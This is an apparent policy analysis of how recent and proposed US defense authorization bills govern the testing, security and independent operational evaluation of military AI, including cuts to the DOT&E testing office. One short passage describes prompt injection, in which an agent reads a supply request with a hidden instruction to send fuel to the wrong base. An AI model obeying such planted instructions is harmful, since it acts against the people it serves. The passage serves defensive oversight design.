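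Supporters care more that a permanent arrangement exists at all. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that oversight "can't be ad hoc". Section 1533 assigns the work to a team until the end of 2030, when the team must hand it over to a successor.

The Secretary had until 1 June 2026 to establish the team. Basumallik and colleagues, writing the following month, list the deadline without saying whether the department met it. They see the required briefings as a chance for Congress to check on progress. But the 30 days begin only when the department completes a milestone, so if it never completes one, no briefing falls due. The next deadline is 1 January 2027, by which the Secretary must name "functional leads", organizations that oversee AI in particular areas of work. The CDAO is the lead for business systems.

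### Security policy

Because a model can pass every accuracy test and still be easy to attack, Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 act required a department-wide AI security policy by 16 June 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists the threats the policy must address, including prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), model extraction (copying a model by querying it), and malicious code inside a saved model file. Legis1's account of the section includes data poisoning, which is not on the list by name, though "model tampering" or "supply chain attacks" could cover it.

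The policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, so it overlaps with the assessment framework due a year later. The Secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to consider unauthorized AI software as well as approved tools. This is sensible because testing approved tools doesn't protect documents that staff paste into an unapproved chatbot.

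A companion provision, section 1513, extends security requirements to contractors that develop or host AI for the department, and its list of threats does include data poisoning. The department has to weigh the security benefits against slower AI development. Basumallik and colleagues doubt it will weigh them evenly, given Hegseth's preference for speed, and urge Congress to watch closely.

### Proposals for faster deployment and for AI agents

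The House's May 2026 draft would push the department to test much faster. Its section 1512, unrelated to the 2026 section of the same number, would direct the CDAO to create an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework", with the goal of having new AI systems running on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. By comparison, security testing of the department's version of ChatGPT took months.

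Under the draft, the framework would still have to include adversarial testing and supply chain checks, and comply with existing test rules. Much of the saving would come from reusing earlier security paperwork. Reuse works well for the servers and access controls around a model, which may not have changed, but poorly for the model's behavior, because a new version can fail on questions that the old one answered correctly.

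The CDAO would have to measure how long evaluation and deployment take, and report to Congress each year through 2030 on progress toward the 30-day goal. The draft doesn't require a similar annual report on how many models failed or what problems testers missed. The office would have the data for one, because the draft calls for a registry to track each system's performance and security. The draft also lists several earlier provisions that the new framework must fit, including section 1544 of the 2024 act, but omits the assessment framework in section 1533. This may be an oversight, but if it isn't corrected, the office could end up with a fast process for approving models and a separate, slower one for judging their quality.

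The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill concentrates on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using other software. According to the table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), section 1641 concerns an "ecosystem" for using agents "at scale and speed", and section 1642 concerns security standards for them. The committee's summary calls these standards "authoritative" and says they would apply across the department. The bill also has sections on adversarial AI and on a "functional bill of materials" for AI.

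Separate standards for agents make sense because testing the underlying model is not enough. Suppose a language model reads a supply request containing a hidden instruction to send fuel to the wrong base. If the model only writes summaries, the worst result is a bad summary that a clerk may notice. If it can also place orders, the fuel may be on its way before anyone checks. The model is the same in both cases, so testers also need to examine what the agent has permission to do, which actions need a person's approval, and whether anyone can reverse them. Section 1545 called for the department to study this problem in 2023. SASC's bill would pair the new standards with a push to deploy agents widely, so it will matter which the department does first.

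## Independent operational testing and the role of DOT&E

The CDAO promotes AI and also runs most of the checks described so far. DOT&E, the official who oversees operational testing, is responsible only for judging systems, not for delivering them. Congress created the position in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an Army anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed tests.

### What the law lets the director do

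Under section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell both chambers of Congress the reasons for any removal. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and has a right to see the department's test data.

The military services conduct the field tests, but for a major program, a service cannot begin operational testing until the director has approved the test plan in writing. Afterward the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Full-rate production cannot begin until Congress has that report, but the Secretary can then buy the weapon even if the director has called it ineffective.

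DOT&E keeps an oversight list made up mainly of major programs, and the director can add others. If the truck classifier arrived as a cheap software upgrade to an existing drone, DOT&E would look at it only if the drone was already on the list or the director added it.

The 2024 act's AI subtitle does not mention DOT&E, but this matters less for AI inside a weapon, because the older law covers the weapon as a whole. In December 2024 DOT&E also issued its own guidance, DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing uses real munitions to learn how well a system survives or destroys its target. The guidance is of little use, however, for a system that nobody from DOT&E is assigned to.

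### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In his memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Accounts of the staff cut range from half the office to three quarters, mostly because they count different things. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, so a reduction to 45 cut the staff by roughly half. The higher figure is based on authorized civilian positions, which fell 76 percent, from 126 to 30, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of both armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren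 (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists authorized civilian positions by team in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its list adds up to 89 before the cut, and it shows that the office has since regained some ground:

| Team | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
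| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Staffing has recovered unevenly. Cyber assessment is nearly back to its old size, while the land team has about a quarter of its former positions.

The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts do not explain all 92 removals. Even so, the number of programs per civilian position outside the front office rose from about 3.7 before the cut to about 4.6 in January 2026. These figures understate the increase in workload, because Hegseth also ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that manages the department's raw test data.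 According to the letter, staff told GAO that they lost access to that data for roughly two months, and that some of them were now covering kinds of warfare they did not know well.

Supporters of the cut can point to former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), who thought that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. Senator Elizabeth Warren disagreed, predicting in a June 2025 statement (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) that the decision "will cost service members' lives". GAO's finding, as the 2026 letter quotes it, falls between these views: a higher risk that troops receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". I think GAO's description is the most defensible, because a smaller DOT&E makes it more likely that a weapon's problems go unrecorded but doesn't make the weapon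 itself worse.

According to the letter, the office had also taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website by 31 July 2026. The law that the letter cites requires an unclassified version for Congress, which is not quite the same as requiring it to be posted online. Still, these reports were the main way for outsiders to learn how weapons, including any with AI, had performed in operational testing.

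### What Congress did in response

House appropriators were the first to object to the cuts. Their June 2025 report referred to the "increasing need" for independent operational testing, according to Bertuca's *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* (2025). In October, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that there was "no evidence" the department had assessed the effects of the cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

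SASC requested the GAO review in its report on the fiscal 2026 bill. Section 904 of the act went further. According to the 2026 letter, it requires the Secretary to ensure that each year's budget request is large enough for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and that there is money for outside research support. This is mandatory, but the Secretary decides how much is enough, which is a common weakness in such requirements. The letter's signers say the department is not meeting the requirement and, as of May 2026, had not delivered the analysis Congress ordered of the cuts.

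Appropriators' fiscal 2026 agreement included $336 million for the Pentagon's test activities, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. Hegseth's estimate of $300 million in annual savings looks odd beside that figure, because it would take most of the money unless he was counting costs elsewhere in the department. The letter includes a question about who produced the estimate.

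The House bill for fiscal 2027 has a section titled "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation", according to Bill Sponsor. This may be a response to DOT&E's loss of its senior civilian deputies. GAO found that those deputies had given the office more equal standing with the military leaders of weapon programs. No section title in SASC's bill, S. 4784, mentions the office, which is a little surprising because the bill would give DOT&E a large new job.

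### The RAIDA Act and SASC's version

The job comes from a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed announced on 8 June 2026. Reed is the senior Democrat on SASC, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) presents the bill partly as a response to the department's attempts to blacklist AI companies that insisted on limits for their products. Two days after the announcement, SASC approved a defense bill with its own version, section 1647.

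The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (RAIDA Act; Coons and Reed, 2026) would write into law much of the department's existing review process for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input once someone activates them. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would review each system twice.

The first review comes before prototyping or formal development. The Under Secretary checks, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise judgment over the use of force and accounts for risks to bystanders, and that there is a plan for realistic testing. The second review comes before fielding. By then, the developers must have shown that crews can control the system, lawyers must have updated their legal review, and there must be a way to monitor the system for changes that could make it fail.

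Subsection (f) separately requires DOT&E to ensure that each covered system works as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". A fixed set of test images is not enough to test this, because an adaptive adversary changes its tactics in response to the system. For example, an enemy that notices the classifier misses trucks under nets could start covering all its trucks. A realistic test would have a team play the enemy, let it see what worked, and fly the drone again after the team had adapted.

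The duty applies however the department buys the system, and whether or not the system is on DOT&E's oversight list. This would close a loophole. GAO heard concerns that the services may be using fast-track purchasing routes to avoid operational testing. One such route, the middle tier of acquisition, had roughly 110 programs in February 2026, and only 15 were on DOT&E's list.

SASC kept the structure but narrowed it, as the text on Bill Sponsor shows:

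| Subject | RAIDA Act | S. 4784, section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, with exceptions | Lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting |
| Reviewer | The Under Secretary | The Under Secretary or someone the Secretary designates |
| Realistic testing | DOT&E | DOT&E or the director's designee |
| Lower-risk systems | All test duties apply | Only the relevant test duties apply |
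| Length of a verification | Three years | Three years |
| Incident repository | None | Required |

The narrower coverage is sensible because the RAIDA Act's term "artificial intelligence capability" could include a payroll tool, and DOT&E has no special expertise in payroll. The truck classifier would probably remain covered if its marks help confirm a target for a strike. Its coverage is less clear if the drone carrying it has no weapons, because both bills exempt "unarmed platforms".

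A bigger problem is that section 1647 does not require the director's designee to be independent of the people who want the weapon. S. 4784 also provides for a new robotics command, whose commander would be the main operational test authority for autonomous systems, according to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk. If the director named that commander as designee, the future user of the drones would be in charge of testing them.

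Both versions require the Under Secretary to confirm before development that test plans exist, but neither requires confirmation before fielding that the system passed its operational tests. Subsection (f) covers those tests but does not make fielding wait for DOT&E's conclusion. The older law does hold back full-rate production of a major program, but it would not help with a small program or a software update.

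Subsection (f) also has a smaller drafting conflict with section 139. The subsection covers both developmental and operational testing, but section 139 has long limited the director to an advisory role in developmental testing. Neither bill amends section 139.

SASC's main addition is a central incident repository for reports of failures, unexpected behavior and near misses. It would include cases where a system picked a target against the commander's intent but nobody fired. The department would have to model the repository on aviation safety reporting where practicable, look for trends, and share the lessons. A separate clause would let operators raise concerns about reliability without fear of reprisal.

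Reports in the repository could reveal problems that a test misses. If crews in one foggy valley keep reporting false marks, analysts may spot the pattern long before the next review. But a report would not trigger a retest or suspend a system's verification. SASC describes the whole section as temporary, until the technology needs less oversight, but sets no end date.

### A classifier that changes every month

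Under both bills, a verification is valid for three years and also covers any "substantially similar variant" of the verified system. Covering variants is fine for a missile with only cosmetic changes, but it works much less well for software.

Suppose the drone is armed, so the bills clearly cover it, and the contractor retrains the truck classifier every month. Up to 36 updates would then occur during the period of one verification. If each update counts as a substantially similar variant, none needs a new review by the Under Secretary.

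Suppose the verified version of a classifier finds 92 percent of trucks in fog. Each month's new training images come mostly from clear weather, and each retraining lowers that rate by half a percentage point. On a test set of 500 foggy images, that is a difference of two or three trucks, well within the range of chance, so each version looks almost the same as the one before it. After 36 updates, the classifier finds only 74 percent of trucks in fog.

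The text partly guards against this, because a variant must be similar to a system that the department actually verified. The natural comparison is therefore between version 36 and the original, and an 18-point difference is hard to call insubstantial. But the bills do not define a substantial difference or specify who makes the comparison, so a program office could compare each version only with the previous month's and never see a problem.

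Subsection (f) has retesting rules of its own, and they don't depend on whether an update is a similar variant:

- After initial operational testing, changes to the system must go through "appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features still work.
- Testers must identify new operating states, and the director can order more testing of them.
- The part of the department that owns the system must monitor it for changes that call for more testing.

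The first rule clearly covers a monthly update, but it tests only critical safety features. The switch that lets an operator shut down the drone is one, but accuracy in fog may not be, although it should count if a false mark can lead to a strike on a civilian truck. The rule also applies "as directed by the Director", so it depends on DOT&E having someone available to direct the testing.

The second rule probably does not cover retraining. An operating state is an activity such as searching, tracking or attacking. Retraining can change which trucks the classifier finds without adding a state or changing how the drone moves between states. SASC would weaken this rule slightly by covering only "substantially" revised states.

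The monitoring rule is more promising, since someone tracking the drone's results in fog could notice the decline. But the organization that owns the drone and has to pay for the retest makes the first judgment.

Subsection (f) gives DOT&E enough authority to close the gap but does not close it by itself. Congress could close most of it by adding two sentences. One would require the department to compare every update with the version it originally verified, under each important condition. The other would end the verification if performance under any of those conditions fell by more than a set amount. Most of the comparison could run automatically overnight, and both bills already call for automated test tools where feasible.

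### The case for an independent tester

The argument for giving this testing to DOT&E depends on three claims: that developers and buyers have reasons to overlook problems, that laboratory results don't establish how a system will perform in the field, and that DOT&E can do the testing well.

Few people would dispute that contractors and program managers have incentives to present test results favorably. A contractor wants the next payment, and a program manager wants to stay on schedule. Without lying, either can make a system look better by reporting its overall score instead of its score in fog.

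The services already have operational test organizations separate from their program offices, which is partly why Hegseth could call some of DOT&E's functions redundant. That complaint is stronger than usual for AI, because a classifier used for strikes could face the CDAO's process under section 1544(b), the new assessment framework, two reviews by the Under Secretary and DOT&E's testing. Some of that is clearly duplication, and the offices should be able to share one set of field data.

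Sharing data does not remove the need for an independent evaluator, because the service testers still answer to service leaders who may badly want the drone. DOT&E can tell Congress that a test was inadequate without asking those leaders first. I think this is the strongest reason to keep the office, and it applies to AI as much as to rifles.

The gap between laboratory and field performance is well established, and an enemy who adapts widens it. The best objection to field testing is that the software changes too fast. If a test takes six months to plan, fly and write up, a classifier that is updated monthly will have changed six times by the time the report is finished.

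This is a good argument against relying on one big test at the end, but a weaker one against field testing. Much of what testers learn in the field concerns things that monthly retraining doesn't change, such as the camera, the radio link, the crew's habits and the enemy's tricks. They also learn which conditions cause trouble, and can add those to the automated checks for later versions. If an update changes how the crew uses the drone, the old field results lose much of their value and testers have to fly the drone again.

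In a December 2025 review cited in the members' letter, GAO likewise recommended involving testers early and testing in rapid cycles. It found that the department's policies mostly did not reflect these practices. The department had not acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

The complaint that DOT&E slows acquisition is much older than military AI. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* describes an earlier round of reform in which the armed services committees looked for anyone who might be delaying purchases and targeted DOT&E first. J. Michael Gilmore, then the director, replied that operational tests could not give up rigor to save time and money.

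Section 218 of the fiscal 2026 act created an alternative test pathway, meant to be faster, that some software and fast-moving programs can use, though War on the Rocks notes that access is not guaranteed. Section 211 of S. 4784 would adjust the pathway, in one subsection by replacing a reference to "software and covered hardware" with a reference to the department's formal software purchasing route. This change seems to favor programs like the monthly classifier over the drone that carries it. The faster pathway is reasonable for such software, provided that someone still tests the classifier and drone together in flight.

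The claim about DOT&E's capacity is now the weakest of the three. Subsection (f) would have the director ensure that every covered system works, whatever its size. Retraining just 20 systems monthly would produce 240 updates a year for an office that has 38 civilian positions outside its front office and already has 173 programs on its list. Automated checks could handle most updates, but people would still have to design the checks and investigate failures.

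Without more staff to review test plans, DOT&E could delay the fielding of drones, and commanders would blame independent testing rather than the staff shortage. The director could avoid the backlog by naming designees, as SASC's version allows, but the obvious candidates are the services' own testers. The department would then again rely on the people Congress created DOT&E to check.
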